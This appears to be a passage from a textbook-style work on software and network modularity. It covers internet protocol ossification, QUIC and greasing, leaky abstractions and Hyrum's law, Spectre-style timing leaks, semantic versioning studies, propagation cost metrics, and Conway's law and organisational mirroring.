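The hourglass is weak evidence for the model, since the modelers were looking for it. The results on quality and age are more interesting because they suggest that a protocol's dominance is little evidence of its quality. But the model leaves out what the protocols do, which weakens its account of IP in particular. The reviewer's explanation would produce a single addressing protocol even if the competition worked quite differently.

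### How the waist hardened

IPv4, the version of IP most people know, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for every phone and laptop to have its own. So the home router in the example probably did something that its place in the stack doesn't allow.

Say the laptop has the private address 192.168.1.20 and Chrome is using port 51000. In outgoing packets, the router replaces these with its own public address and a free port, perhaps 40001, and records the substitution in a table. When a reply comes for port 40001, the router looks up the entry and forwards the packet to the laptop. This process, called *network address translation*, lets a whole household share one public address, but a computer outside can't connect to the laptop first, because the table has no entry for that connection.

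In Beck's view, address translation weakens IP because it no longer lets any computer send packets to any other. By his theorem, more networks can support the weaker layer, but fewer applications can run on it. Those excluded include applications in which home computers contact one another directly. He suggests that this tradeoff helps explain why translation spread despite objections. He notes that other ways to share an address would have still let any computer send packets to any other.

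Translation also requires the router to read port numbers, which belong to the transport layer, so the router has to be built for the packet formats of TCP and its simpler alternative, UDP. Many home routers cannot handle packets from a new transport protocol. Although IP can in theory carry anything, in practice a new protocol has to look like TCP or UDP to get through.

Other machines in the middle of the network, often called *middleboxes*, caused similar trouble. Firewalls look for suspicious packets, and other devices store copies of web pages or adjust connections to make them faster. Many of them read parts of the transport layer's labels, and their makers wrote rules based on the traffic they saw at the time. Some firewalls came to require that a field be zero because it always had been. This is an example of Hyrum's law, the observation that people come to depend on whatever a system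 visibly does. Blumenthal and Clark had warned in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* that the demands of a more commercial internet might compromise its original principles.

Engineers ran into the problem when they introduced version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Some middleboxes broke connections with an unfamiliar version number. The designers therefore left the old field permanently set to version 1.2 and put the real number elsewhere in the message.

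Replacing IP itself is harder because the routers along the way also have to change. IPv6, first standardized in 1995, has vastly more addresses than IPv4. A computer that has only IPv6 can't talk directly to one that has only IPv4, so most networks that adopt IPv6 have to run both. Early adopters did this extra work for little benefit. Akhshabi and Dovrolis argued in 2011 that IPv6 was losing to IPv4 because it offered almost nothing that IPv4 didn't, and they recommended presenting it as a second protocol for new services.

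At that time, well under 1 percent of Google's users reached it over IPv6. In 2025, thirty years after the first IPv6 standard, the company's public measurements put the share between 40 and 50 percent. So an ossified waist can change, though slowly, and IPv6 spread without offering the new services that Akhshabi and Dovrolis thought would help it. The shortage of addresses, which their model doesn't include, gave network owners a reason to switch.

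### Hiding the labels

Engineers who wanted to improve TCP faced both obstacles. Middleboxes interfered with changes to its labels, and TCP is part of the operating system, so users got a new version only when they updated their computers. Google began work on an alternative called QUIC in 2012, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, published a version of it in 2021.

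QUIC does the work of TCP, including retries and congestion control, but it travels inside UDP packets, which home routers can already translate. Browsers include their own copy of QUIC, so Google can change it by updating Chrome. QUIC also combines connection setup with the agreement on encryption, which usually saves a round trip before the browser can request a page.

QUIC encrypts most of its header as well as the data. A middlebox between the two ends can read the addresses, the ports, a connection identifier and a few other bits. It can't see packet numbers or acknowledgements, so middlebox makers can't write rules that depend on them, and the designers of QUIC can change them later. The opening packets are an exception, because anyone who sees them can work out the keys that encrypt them.

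This is Parnas's information hiding, enforced by encryption. Liskov could rely on a compiler to keep programmers out of a module's internals, but no compiler checks the machines that strangers connect to the internet.

Network operators had used TCP's visible labels to measure delays and find faults. QUIC makes this harder because it hides most of that information. The standard includes one optional bit that the two ends can flip once per round trip, so an observer can estimate the delay without learning anything else. Some networks also block or slow down UDP, so browsers still need to fall back to TCP at times.

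Encryption can't protect every field, because two computers with no earlier contact must exchange some readable fields before they can agree on a key. Engineers deliberately vary the contents of these fields. A browser that opens a TLS connection sends a list of the encryption methods and extensions it supports, and the standard requires the server to ignore any entry it doesn't recognise. If every browser sent the same familiar entries for ten years, a server that crashed on unknown ones could go unnoticed until someone introduced a new extension, and by then there might be millions of such servers.

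Chrome therefore adds meaningless entries, chosen at random from a reserved set. A faulty server then fails immediately, while its maker is still testing it and few people depend on it. Engineers call this *greasing*, after the grease that keeps an unused joint from seizing up. Similarly, the two ends of a QUIC connection can agree to vary a bit that is normally 1, so that no middlebox can safely use it to recognise QUIC.

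Greasing protects only the fields that someone varies. TLS reserves just 16 values for most of its lists, so a careless programmer could write a server that ignores those 16 but rejects any other value it doesn't recognize.

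## Finding what users depend on that nobody promised

A server that rejects unfamiliar TLS values relies on something the standard never guaranteed. Most modules with many users end up with a few who rely on accidental behavior like this, which makes the module hard to change. Other modules hide too little, so their users have to learn what is underneath. Engineers call both problems leaks, but the remedies differ. Users of a module that hides too little need to learn more about it or find a better one, while those who rely on accidental behavior have to stop unless the module's owner decides to guarantee it.

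### Two queries with the same answer

Spolsky (2002), in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, claimed that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". One of his examples was SQL, a language in which programmers describe the data they want and the database works out how to find it. Spolsky reported that some databases answer a query much faster if it asks for rows "where a=b and b=c and a=c" than if it asks only for "a=b and b=c". The third condition follows from the other two, so both queries return the same rows.

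An answer to the Stack Overflow question *sql question from joel spolsky article* suggests a reason. The database may have an index for *a* and *c* but not for *b*, and an index lets it jump straight to the rows with a given value.

Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are in separate tables of 1,000, a million and 1,000 rows. A crude database that doesn't infer that *a* must equal *c* might start by comparing every *a* with every *b*, which takes a billion comparisons. If the query also states that *a* = *c*, the database can first look up each *a* in the index for *c*, which takes 1,000 quick lookups. If only two pairs match, it then compares those two with the million values of *b*. At ten million comparisons a second, the query takes 100 seconds without that condition and about a fifth of a second with it.

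A better database would work out the extra condition itself. With one that can't, a programmer has to learn about indexes and read the query plan (the list of steps the database will take), work that SQL was supposed to make unnecessary.

Leaks can also produce wrong results. Spolsky described a mail system that looked in each user's home directory for instructions to forward their email. The directories were on another computer, but the software made remote files look local. When that computer went down, the mail system couldn't find the instructions and didn't forward incoming messages.

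### A list that happens to be sorted

Suppose a bank's software has a function that returns the customers in a city. Under its contract, it must return each customer exactly once, in any order. The first version stores customers alphabetically, so the list always comes back sorted, and other programmers notice. One of them looks up names in it by binary search, which checks the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the target name, and repeats.

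Later the owners switch to faster storage, and the names come back as Davis, Baker, Evans, Adams, Clark. The new version still meets the contract. But a binary search for Baker checks Evans first and discards Evans and everything after it. It then checks Davis, discards Davis and everything after that, and reports that the bank has no customer called Baker.

Parnas regretted promising an order for his circular shifts that no other module needed, whereas here a program came to need an order that nobody had promised. Hyrum's law is named after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who changed low-level code that many other programs used and found that they constantly depended on behavior nobody had promised. In his wording, given enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". This includes speed, since people come to count on whatever speed they are used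 to.

*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021), a Google engineer's account, describes how code comes to depend on the order of entries in Java's HashMap, which stores pairs of keys and values. The documentation includes a warning that this order is not guaranteed. In practice, it stays the same for years and then sometimes changes in a new version of Java. By then, a large company may have thousands of pieces of code that depend on it, most of them by accident. For example, a programmer writes a test, sees the results come out in a certain order and makes the test check for that order.

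A hash function turns a piece of data into a number, which programs often use to decide where to store it. *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, from the site of Google's open-source code library Abseil, says that Google introduced GoodFastHash as a faster alternative to the standard function and noted in a comment that the algorithm could change. Tests came to rely on the order it produced anyway, and production systems used its numbers as permanent labels for stored results. A new algorithm would have changed those labels, making the old results impossible to find. These dependencies held up improvements to the function.

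### Parts that make assumptions about the rest

Modules can also fail to fit together when each one works as specified. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes building Aesop, a system that generates design tools for software architects. The team planned to combine four existing parts: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for broadcasting messages between tools, and a generator for calls from one program to another. All four were in C or C++, had worked in other projects and came with their source code. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and at first it needed several minutes to save a diagram with about 20 objects.

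Three of the four parts contained an *event loop*, code that waits for something to happen and then selects what to run next. Each part was written as if its own loop would be in charge, and the loops were incompatible. The team had to work out how the graphical toolkit's loop worked and rewrite it so that it also checked for broadcast messages. They never found time to adapt the loop in the call generator.

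The database was designed for tools that worked independently, so it locked data to keep them from interfering with one another. But Aesop's tools gave each other work. If one tool locked a design and then called another to change part of it, the second would wait for the lock while the first waited for the second, and neither could continue. The team eventually wrote its own system for coordinating access to the database.

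Ordinary contracts don't cover assumptions like these, which concern the whole program rather than a single caller. A programmer may write a module assuming that it controls the program or that certain other parts never cooperate. Garlan and colleagues sorted the assumptions that caused trouble into four groups, covering the parts, the connections between them, the overall layout, and the order in which programmers build the parts. They recommended writing these assumptions down.

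Fourteen years later, in a follow-up paper, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) found that programmers were reusing thousands of lines for every line they wrote. Shared frameworks and standards had prevented many mismatches, but few people documented their assumptions. A common repair is a *wrapper*, a layer of code that gives a part the interface the other parts expect. Adding one can require rewriting almost all of the part if, for example, its calculations are mixed up with its screen display. Building a small working version early is probably the easiest way to find mismatches, because two event loops that can't share a program will conflict within days.

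### Leaks in the processor

A processor's specification lists its instructions and the results they must produce, but it generally doesn't say how long each instruction takes. In January 2018, researchers announced two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that exploited this gap.

To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next, carry them out early, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work doesn't affect any result that the specification covers, but it can leave data in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds what the processor has used recently.

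Say a program is written to find a secret digit, 7, that it isn't allowed to read. It prepares ten items in slow main memory, numbered 0 to 9, and gets the processor to work ahead by reading the secret and then fetching the item with that number. The processor detects that the program has no right to the secret and discards the result, but item 7 stays in the cache. The program then times a read of each item. Nine take perhaps 100 nanoseconds and item 7 takes only a few, which reveals that the digit is 7. The program can repeat this to read more of the memory it isn't allowed to read.

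Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, and Spectre let one program trick another into revealing its data. Operating systems countered Meltdown by keeping most of their memory out of reach while ordinary programs run, which slows programs that call on the operating system often. In 2018, partly because of Spectre, Chrome began running each site in its own process for most desktop users. The Abseil project, which hosts Google's book on software engineering, uses these attacks to argue that a team should always be able to change what its software depends on, because otherwise it can't install fixes like these.

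Processors can also miscalculate. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Meta traced missing rows in a database to a single core, one of the units in a processor that run programs. When that core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and rounded down to a whole number, it gave 0 instead of 156. The software used this calculation to find a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it. The same core calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. Like the gateway at MIT that swapped bytes, the core reported no error.

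Several large operators have published rates of faulty chips. In *Cores that Don't Count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba and reported about 3.6 faulty ones per 10,000 in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023). In 2025, Meta put the rate for the chips it uses for AI at about one in a thousand. These figures don't show that the problem is getting worse, because the companies used different tests on different chips, and a better test finds more faults.

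Someone with one computer can ignore these rates, since at Alibaba's rate the chance that its processor is faulty is about 1 in 2,800. But an operator with 100,000 processors would have about 36 faulty ones, and a calculation spread over 16,000 AI chips would include about 16 faulty ones at Meta's rate. These operators have to check results at a higher level or regularly test their processors on problems with known answers. Both take processor time away from useful work.

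### How often updates break programs

Many libraries, which are collections of code for other programs to use, follow a convention called *semantic versioning*. A version number such as 4.2.1 has three parts. Maintainers should raise the first when a change may break programs that use the library, the second when they add features, and the third when they only fix bugs. A programmer should therefore be able to move from 4.2.1 to 4.3.0 without trouble.

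*Semantic Versioning versus Breaking Changes* (Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser, 2014) compared successive releases over seven years in Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, looking for breaking changes such as a removed function or a different type signature. About a third of releases had at least one. The rate was the same whether maintainers had raised the first part of the version number or only the second, so the number was almost no help in predicting breaking changes.

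Ochoa and colleagues repeated the work with a revised method in *Breaking Bad?* (2022) and found much higher compliance. Of the 119,879 library upgrades they examined, 83.4 percent followed the convention, and that share rose over time. They also checked whether 293,817 programs that used the libraries relied on the parts that had changed. Only 7.9 percent of these programs were affected, because most of the breaking changes were in code that none of them used.

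This suggests that version numbers are a useful guide but can't replace testing. Both studies compared only what a compiler can see. If the bank released its new customer function as a library update, neither study would count it as a breaking change, even though the binary search would fail. Programs that depend on one version of a language model can fail in a similar way when the model changes.

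### Signs of a leak

Several signs suggest that a module is leaking:

1. Two requests that the contract treats as equivalent take very different amounts of time.
2. The calling code contains something that makes sense only to someone who knows the module's internals, such as a redundant condition in a query or a fixed pause before reading a result.
3. A change that keeps the contract makes someone else's tests fail.
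4. People who use the module keep asking the same expert how it works, as the programmers at the telephone company did with George.

A module's owner can also look for accidental dependence before a change exposes it. They can list everything a user could observe, such as the order of results, the wording of error messages, the rounding of numbers and the time each call takes, and then cross off whatever the contract promises. Users may come to rely on anything left.

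### Randomising what nobody promised

The owner can deliberately vary some of these behaviours so that nobody can rely on them, as browsers do when they send random reserved values in TLS connections (known as greasing). The owner of a C++ standard library could do the same with its sort function, which doesn't guarantee the order of tied items. If a program sorts customers by surname, two Smiths can come out in either order.

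Google wanted to replace the sorting algorithm in the standard library of LLVM, a widely used set of open-source tools for building compilers, because it could take time proportional to the square of the number of items on unlucky inputs. For a million items, that is on the order of a trillion steps, compared with about 20 million for a good algorithm. But LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* reports that Google found a couple of thousand tests that depended on how sorting and related functions handled ties. Dionne (2021), reviewing the proposed change in *Unspecified behavior randomization in libcxx*, noted that the failing tests would prevent engineers from adopting the new algorithm, although the tests relied on behavior the library never guaranteed.

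The engineers solved this by adding an option to shuffle the items before sorting them. A test that depends on the order of two tied items then fails about half the time, so it has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten runs in a row. The engineers could fix these tests gradually before switching algorithms. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes the switch and the bugs it exposed.

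Shuffling takes extra computing time and makes results hard to reproduce, which makes debugging much harder. Engineers therefore let users fix the *seed*, the number that determines the shuffle, to get the same order again. Programs that store results for reuse may also reuse fewer of them if tied items come out in a different order each time.

Google's Java team also randomised the iteration order of HashMap. It had to ask other teams to repair their tests once, but without randomisation it would have had to ask again at a later upgrade. Since 2012, Go has randomised the iteration order of its maps and Python has randomised its hashing by default.

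Users can come to depend even on random behaviour. Abseil mentions programs that use the random order of a hash table as a slow random-number generator, so removing the randomness would break them. Randomising code can also contain bugs. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes an option that shuffles the sections of a finished program, and its developers had to fix a bug that put some entries in an invalid order. LLVM's developers keep some output fixed because debuggers and similar tools need it to stay the same.

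### Other defences and their costs

Sometimes it is easier to guarantee the behavior users depend on than to have them fix their code. When a new version of Java changed the order in which the testing tool JUnit ran its tests, JUnit's developers specified an order that matched the old one instead of asking all their users to repair their tests. This took little work at the time, but they can no longer change the order freely. A compromise is to offer two functions. LLVM has a separate sort that keeps tied items in their original order, so programmers who need this can use it, and the developers can still improve the ordinary sort.

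Another option is to run users' tests against a module whose internals have changed. LLVM's developers can build a version that goes through certain collections backwards, and by May 2026 this had led to at least three fixes that year. This approach needs access to the users' code, which is easier inside one company than for a public library. It also finds only what the tests check. In *Can We Trust Tests to Automate Dependency Updates?* (2022), Hejderup and Gousios planted simple faults in the libraries used by several hundred well-tested Java projects. On average, the tests caught about half of the faults in libraries the projects used directly and about a third of those in libraries they used through other libraries.

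If a change has to break something, the owner can make it in stages, a process called *deprecation*. They mark the old version as obsolete, warn anyone who starts using it, help existing users move, and remove it when few or none are left. Herrera's *Churn Rule* quotes Google's churn rule, which requires the team behind a change to move its internal users to the new version or make the change without breaking them. The team learns the move once and repeats it, so not every user has to learn it separately.

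The rule is less useful to browser makers, who can't rewrite other people's web pages. Mirian and colleagues (2019) developed a method for deciding when Chrome can safely drop a web feature by weighing the need to remove it against the harm to developers and users. An owner who abandons a deprecation halfway has to maintain both versions. Google's book warns that a poorly run deprecation may take more resources than leaving the old system alone, and says the company is still learning how to do it.

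These defences mostly deal with accidental dependence. When a module hides too little, its owner can improve it, for example by making a database infer the missing condition. Otherwise, users can keep their knowledge of the leak in one module of their own. If all the bank's queries go through one module, only that module's maintainers have to know that the database needs the redundant condition.

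### Does every abstraction leak?

The qualifications in Spolsky's law make it hard to test. As a writer on HackerNoon noted, someone can call any abstraction that doesn't leak trivial, and "to some degree" allows for leaks of almost any size. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that the law is too dogmatic, with the example of software for arithmetic on very large numbers, which gives the same answers on any processor. This is a good counterexample if only the answers matter, but the calculations take longer on some processors than others, so a user with a deadline may still need to know which one the software runs on. Whether an abstraction leaks therefore depends partly on what its users need from it.

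The law also leaves open how often leaks matter. Most people who load a web page never learn what TCP is, and most programmers who use TCP never have to study how it resends data. Spolsky also made the more practical claim that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". He recalled that one thin book about C had covered everything he did in his first internship at Microsoft, but by 2002 he needed about a dozen technologies and still had to know C. This is fair, but he also acknowledged that the newer tools let programmers build things that would have been too complex for them ten or fifteen years earlier.

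Cook (2009), in *Leaky abstractions and hockey stick learning curves*, advised programmers to learn "down until your abstractions no longer leak". This makes sense for a team as a whole but is too much to ask of each member. Suppose it takes three months to learn the internals of a database, and each of ten programmers runs into a leak every five years and loses two weeks to it. The team loses about four weeks a year. Teaching all ten would take 30 months, while teaching one would take three and save that much time in a little over three years, if that person can solve the others' problems quickly.

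This calculation includes only the leaks that people notice. Someone will complain about a query that takes 100 seconds, but people may not notice when a search wrongly finds no customer called Baker at the bank, because the program finishes on time and the answer looks normal.

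## Checking the division in the code and in the organisation

A team can choose its boundaries well, write contracts and repair leaks, and still end up with tangled modules. Each time a programmer in a hurry calls a function meant to be private to another module, the code moves a little further from the planned design. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, report that the commercial managers they worked with almost always thought their designs were highly modular, but that the "pristine black boxes" on the managers' whiteboards rarely matched the links between files in the code. Unlike in an engine, these links are fairly easy to check in software, because a tool can read the code and list them.

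### How far a change can travel

Take a program with four files, A, B, C and D. A *dependency matrix* has a row and a column for each file, and a mark wherever the file in the row uses the file in the column. Suppose A calls a function in B, B calls one in C, C calls one in D, and D calls one in A:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | × | | |
| B | | | × | |
| C | | | | × |
| D | × | | | |

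Changing C may require changing B, which relies on C, then A, which relies on B, and then D. The matrix has only four marks, but a change to any file can lead to changes in all the others.

*Propagation cost* is the average share of a system's files that a change to one file can reach. To calculate it, we count the ordered pairs of files connected by a call or a chain of calls, including each file paired with itself. If *M* is the matrix with a 1 wherever one file calls another, the nonzero entries in *M*² show the pairs connected by a chain of two calls, and those in *M*³ show the pairs connected by a chain of three. Each pair counts once, however many routes connect it. We then divide the count by the number of possible pairs, which is 16 for a system of four files.

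| Arrangement | Itself | One call | Two calls | Three calls | Total | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, as above | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 100% |
| Chain, without D's call to A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 62.5% |
| A, B and C each use only D | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 43.75% |

Removing one of the four links turns the ring into a chain, which is a hierarchy in Parnas's sense because no path of uses leads back to its start. The repair can be small. For example, if D records errors and calls A only to display a warning, D could instead return the warning to whichever file called it.

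The last two arrangements both have three calls but different propagation costs, so the pattern of links matters as well as their number. The average also hides differences between files. When A, B and C all use D, a change to D can affect every file, while a change to any other file affects only that file. This works well if D contains decisions that nobody expects to change, as good design rules do.

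### Linux and Mozilla

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used these methods to compare Linux, which came from an open community, with Mozilla, a web browser first developed by the company Netscape. They found Linux considerably more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, recount that outside developers rejected Mozilla's code because it was too complex, so a team at Netscape redesigned it without changing what it did. The redesigned Mozilla was significantly more modular than the old version and also more modular than Linux.

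In the published version of *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, the researchers called their results "exploratory". An operating system and a browser do different jobs, so the difference between Linux and the first Mozilla might have little to do with who wrote them. The researchers acknowledged in their 2012 paper that no earlier study had rigorously compared like with like. Mozilla's redesign is better evidence because it allows a comparison between two versions of the same browser. The browser's job didn't require the tangled structure, and a team that prioritised modularity could remove it.

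### What the measure misses

The propagation cost of Parnas's index program depends on which links a tool counts. If each module is one file and the tool counts only function calls, the flowchart division has a propagation cost of 9 out of 25, or 36 percent. Master Control calls the other four modules, which don't call one another, so it reaches all five, including itself, and the others reach only themselves. Parnas's own division has a propagation cost of 18 out of 36, or 50 percent. Master Control reaches all six modules, Output reaches four, Alphabetizer three, Circular Shifter and Input two each, and Line Storage only itself.

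By this measure Parnas's division is worse, although his list of changes would require 5 revisions in his division and 16 in the flowchart division. The tool misses the tables in memory that the flowchart modules share. Output makes no calls to Input, but its code depends on how Input packed the characters. Counting a link wherever one module reads a table that another wrote raises the flowchart division to 15 out of 25, or 60 percent.

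Even then the gap is much narrower than the gap in revisions, because propagation cost counts every link as a route a change might take. But a programmer who changes how Line Storage packs its characters without breaking its contract doesn't have to touch anything else. Propagation cost is therefore a poor guide to how well the interfaces hide the modules' internals, and a team that tried only to minimise it might replace explicit function calls with shared data.

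MacCormack and colleagues counted only function calls. Other researchers have counted *global variables*, pieces of data that any part of a program can read or change. Neither count would reveal that two modules compete for time on the same thread of Chrome's renderer.

Another method is to look for files that programmers tend to change together. This can catch a hidden link whatever its cause, but it requires maintenance records, which projects don't all keep in the same way. A team with good records can use both methods. If two files have changed together in 30 of the last 40 updates and neither calls the other, the team should find out why. Perhaps one writes dates to disk in a particular format and the other reads them.

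### Conway's law

The links between modules partly reflect which programmers talked to each other. In 1967 the computer scientist Melvin Conway submitted a paper about this to the *Harvard Business Review*, which, he recalls, rejected it because he had not proved his thesis. *Datamation*, a computing magazine, published it in April 1968. The paper argued that an organisation's designs are bound to be, in words that Colfer and Baldwin quote, "copies of the communication structures" of the people who make them. Fred Brooks called this Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on software projects, and it is still known by that name.

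Conway argued that designers need a rough division of the system before they can start, so that each piece can go to a group. People talk a lot within a group and little or not at all across groups. Two pieces rarely work together by luck, so their designers must agree on an interface. Groups that never communicate can't build a working connection between their pieces, although the pieces may still affect each other in ways that break the system. Choosing the groups therefore settles part of the design. *How do committees invent?* (2022), a reader's summary of Conway's paper, adds that any choice of groups rules out some designs, because the organisation has no path for the communication they would need.

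This argument gives a good reason to expect no working link between modules whose designers have never agreed on anything. It gives a weaker reason to expect a link when the designers talk constantly, since they can still decide to keep their modules separate. Designers can also agree on an interface without talking if someone has published it. For example, the firms that made devices for IBM's System/360 could follow its design rules without attending IBM's meetings.

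Colfer and Baldwin make the claim testable by comparing two matrices. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have one task, and Bob's depends on Alice's. The first matrix shows dependencies between tasks, so it has one mark, in Bob's row and Alice's column. The second shows which of the three people have a tie, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or the same employer. If the organisation *mirrors* the product, both matrices have marks in the same cells, so Alice and Bob have a tie and Carol has none.

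A manager could make this comparison for a real project. If two people's work is linked but they aren't in contact, a change by one will probably surprise the other. Two people who meet every week may be able to cancel the meeting if nothing in their work is linked.

A match between the matrices doesn't show what caused it. Conway thought that an organisation's communication shapes its product. At about the same time, the organisation theorist James Thompson argued that managers should group people whose tasks depend on one another, so that the work shapes the organisation. Colfer and Baldwin remark that management scholars tend to treat the technical links as fixed, while engineers tend to treat the organisation as fixed. Both can change, although changing them takes effort.

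### The same product from two kinds of organisation

If Conway was right, two very different organisations that build the same product should end up with different designs. MacCormack and colleagues tested this with pairs of programs that do the same job and are usually similar in size. One program in each pair came from an open-source project, in which anyone may read and modify the code. These projects depend largely on volunteers in many places. For example, GnuCash, a personal finance program, had 138 contributors in 27 countries. The other program in each pair came from a small team that worked closely together, usually within one company.

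| Product | Open project | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system (smaller versions) | Linux | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

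In every comparison, the close-knit team's product had the higher propagation cost, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. In Solaris, a change to one file could reach more than 2,400 others on average. In the version of Linux compared with it, which had a little over half as many files, a change could reach about 480.

As in the four-file example, these results depend on how the direct links join up, rather than on how many there are. Gnumeric had slightly more direct links than StarCalc relative to its number of files, but its propagation cost was less than half as high.

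Gnumeric's score was still far higher than that of any other open project. MacCormack and colleagues found in the record of changes that one person had made almost 40 percent of them and four people about 70 percent. For Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1 percent, the top four had made less than a quarter. The researchers concluded that Gnumeric was the work of a close-knit group, which fits the theory. But the number of people working on it had fallen from more than 50 to between 10 and 15, and they suggested that its tangled design may have discouraged contributors, so the product may have shaped the organisation here.

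They offered two explanations for the overall pattern. One is that programmers who share an office can solve a problem by looking into one another's modules, which adds links between the modules, while programmers who never meet add fewer. The other is that the designers may choose the structure deliberately. A company may care most about speed and features, while an open project needs code that a newcomer can understand in part. Volunteers may also pick projects that are already modular, so that the tangled ones never become big enough to study.

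If distance itself keeps modules apart, a company could get a more modular product by spreading its programmers out. But if volunteers merely choose projects that are already modular, doing so might only make a tangled product harder to work on. The study can't show which explanation is right. Its sample was small because few open projects were large enough and companies rarely share their code. Companies had later released some of the close-knit teams' products to the public. The researchers also matched products by size and purpose without testing whether they had the same features.

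### How often organisation and product match

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies from many industries. Of the 50 that looked for a match between the structure of the product and that of the organisation, within or among firms, 70 percent found a strong match, 22 percent a partial one and 8 percent none. The sample is not random, and it has far more studies of software than of any other industry.

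Open projects gave the opposite result. Of 18 studies, 10 found no match, 3 a partial match and 5 a strong one. The two papers tested different things, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the matched pairs, where the open projects fitted Conway's law well. MacCormack and colleagues tested whether a loosely organised group makes a loosely connected product. Most of the studies in the review tested whether people whose modules are linked also have ties with one another.

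In many open projects, the code and the organisation aren't divided in the same way. Contributors to FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, worked on the same module on the same day from different parts of the world. A programmer can read the current code, change it, run it and see what happens, and anyone can undo the change if it causes damage. Contributors can learn from the code much of what they would otherwise have to ask each other, so long as each change is small and affects few other files. Conway assumed that designers have to negotiate before their parts can work together, but easy testing makes some of this negotiation unnecessary.

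### When it pays to break the match

Matching the organisation to the product saves effort, because people only have to talk to those whose work affects theirs. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 64 studies of how well firms performed with and without a match. Matched organisations did well in 21 studies, and unmatched ones did poorly in 10. But unmatched organisations did well in 13, and matched ones did poorly in 6.

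The 10 failures all happened because the firms had divided up their people to fit a modular design before they knew how its parts affected one another, so the dependencies they had missed were between groups that barely talked. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford and several other carmakers tried to hand the design and testing of whole modules to their suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai took longer to work out how the parts interacted and seemed to be succeeding when the review appeared in 2016. Whitney's account of mechanical parts that do several jobs at once would lead us to expect this kind of trouble in a car.

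Where the parts do interact strongly, separate firms can succeed by working together as if they were one. Chrysler first gave the supplier of the windshield wipers for its Jeep Cherokee a written interface specification and left it to work alone. The supplier misunderstood parts of the specification, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. The second time, their engineers met in person and phoned each other every day, and the design worked. The specification was a contract in the software sense, but the supplier could only follow it as they understood it. This kind of cooperation takes trust, so Toyota, Honda and Nissan trained their suppliers and set clear rules for sharing the savings.

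A single firm can break the match in the other direction by building a modular product with a close-knit staff. Netscape did this with Mozilla, and Black and Decker with a range of power tools that shared standard components. Colfer and Baldwin think such designs don't arise naturally inside firms, because colleagues who can talk easily tend to let their modules become interdependent. In the successful cases, managers made modularity a top priority.

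### Who knows how the parts fit

A firm whose teams match its current product can improve each part very well and still miss a better way of connecting them. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found this in a 1990 study of companies that made photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns on chips with light. As MacCormack and colleagues summarise it, a different company took the lead with each new generation of equipment. The established firms knew the components well but struggled with what Henderson and Clark called architectural innovations, which change how the components link together.

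Suppose one team designs a machine's lens and another designs the mechanism that positions the chip under it. For years they have needed to exchange only one measurement, so they send it on a form and discuss nothing else. In a new design, heat from the lens starts to shift the chip. Both teams may be excellent, but neither is responsible for asking about heat, and the form has no space for it. A new company without the form is more likely to ask. According to Colfer and Baldwin, the established firms sometimes couldn't see the advantages of the new designs.

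Colfer and Baldwin call this a mirroring trap, and they found it in five of the studies of performance. In the American construction industry, many specialist firms each do one part of a building. This suits current methods, but the firms struggle to adopt improvements that require several of them to change at once. Colfer and Baldwin also cite a study that traced the grounding of two aircraft fleets to design flaws that engineers missed because they relied on working relationships from an earlier design.

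Information hiding need not make the trap worse, even though it encourages people to know as little as possible about other modules. Parnas's benefits depend only on the builders of each module being able to ignore the others. Someone still has to choose the boundaries and notice when they no longer fit. In a 2001 paper that Colfer and Baldwin describe, Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt studied firms that combine parts from many suppliers into one complex product. The suppliers' tasks were neatly divided, but the firm in charge had to coordinate all of them and needed expertise in many technologies whose parts it didn't build.

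Open-source projects often have an equivalent. Most contributors work on small, separate pieces, while a few core members work throughout the code, talk to one another often and agree on the project's direction. Torvalds and his maintainers divide the knowledge of the Linux kernel in a similar way.

Twenty of the performance studies described firms that kept their knowledge broader than their tasks, and all of these firms did well. Colfer and Baldwin point out that researchers tend to study successful companies, so other firms may have paid for the extra knowledge and failed anyway. The extra knowledge is expensive and brings little visible return while the design stays the same. A carmaker that buys all its brakes could let its last brake engineer go and might notice no difference for years, until someone proposed a new suspension and nobody at the company could say whether the brakes would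 still fit.

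## What a learned component does and does not promise

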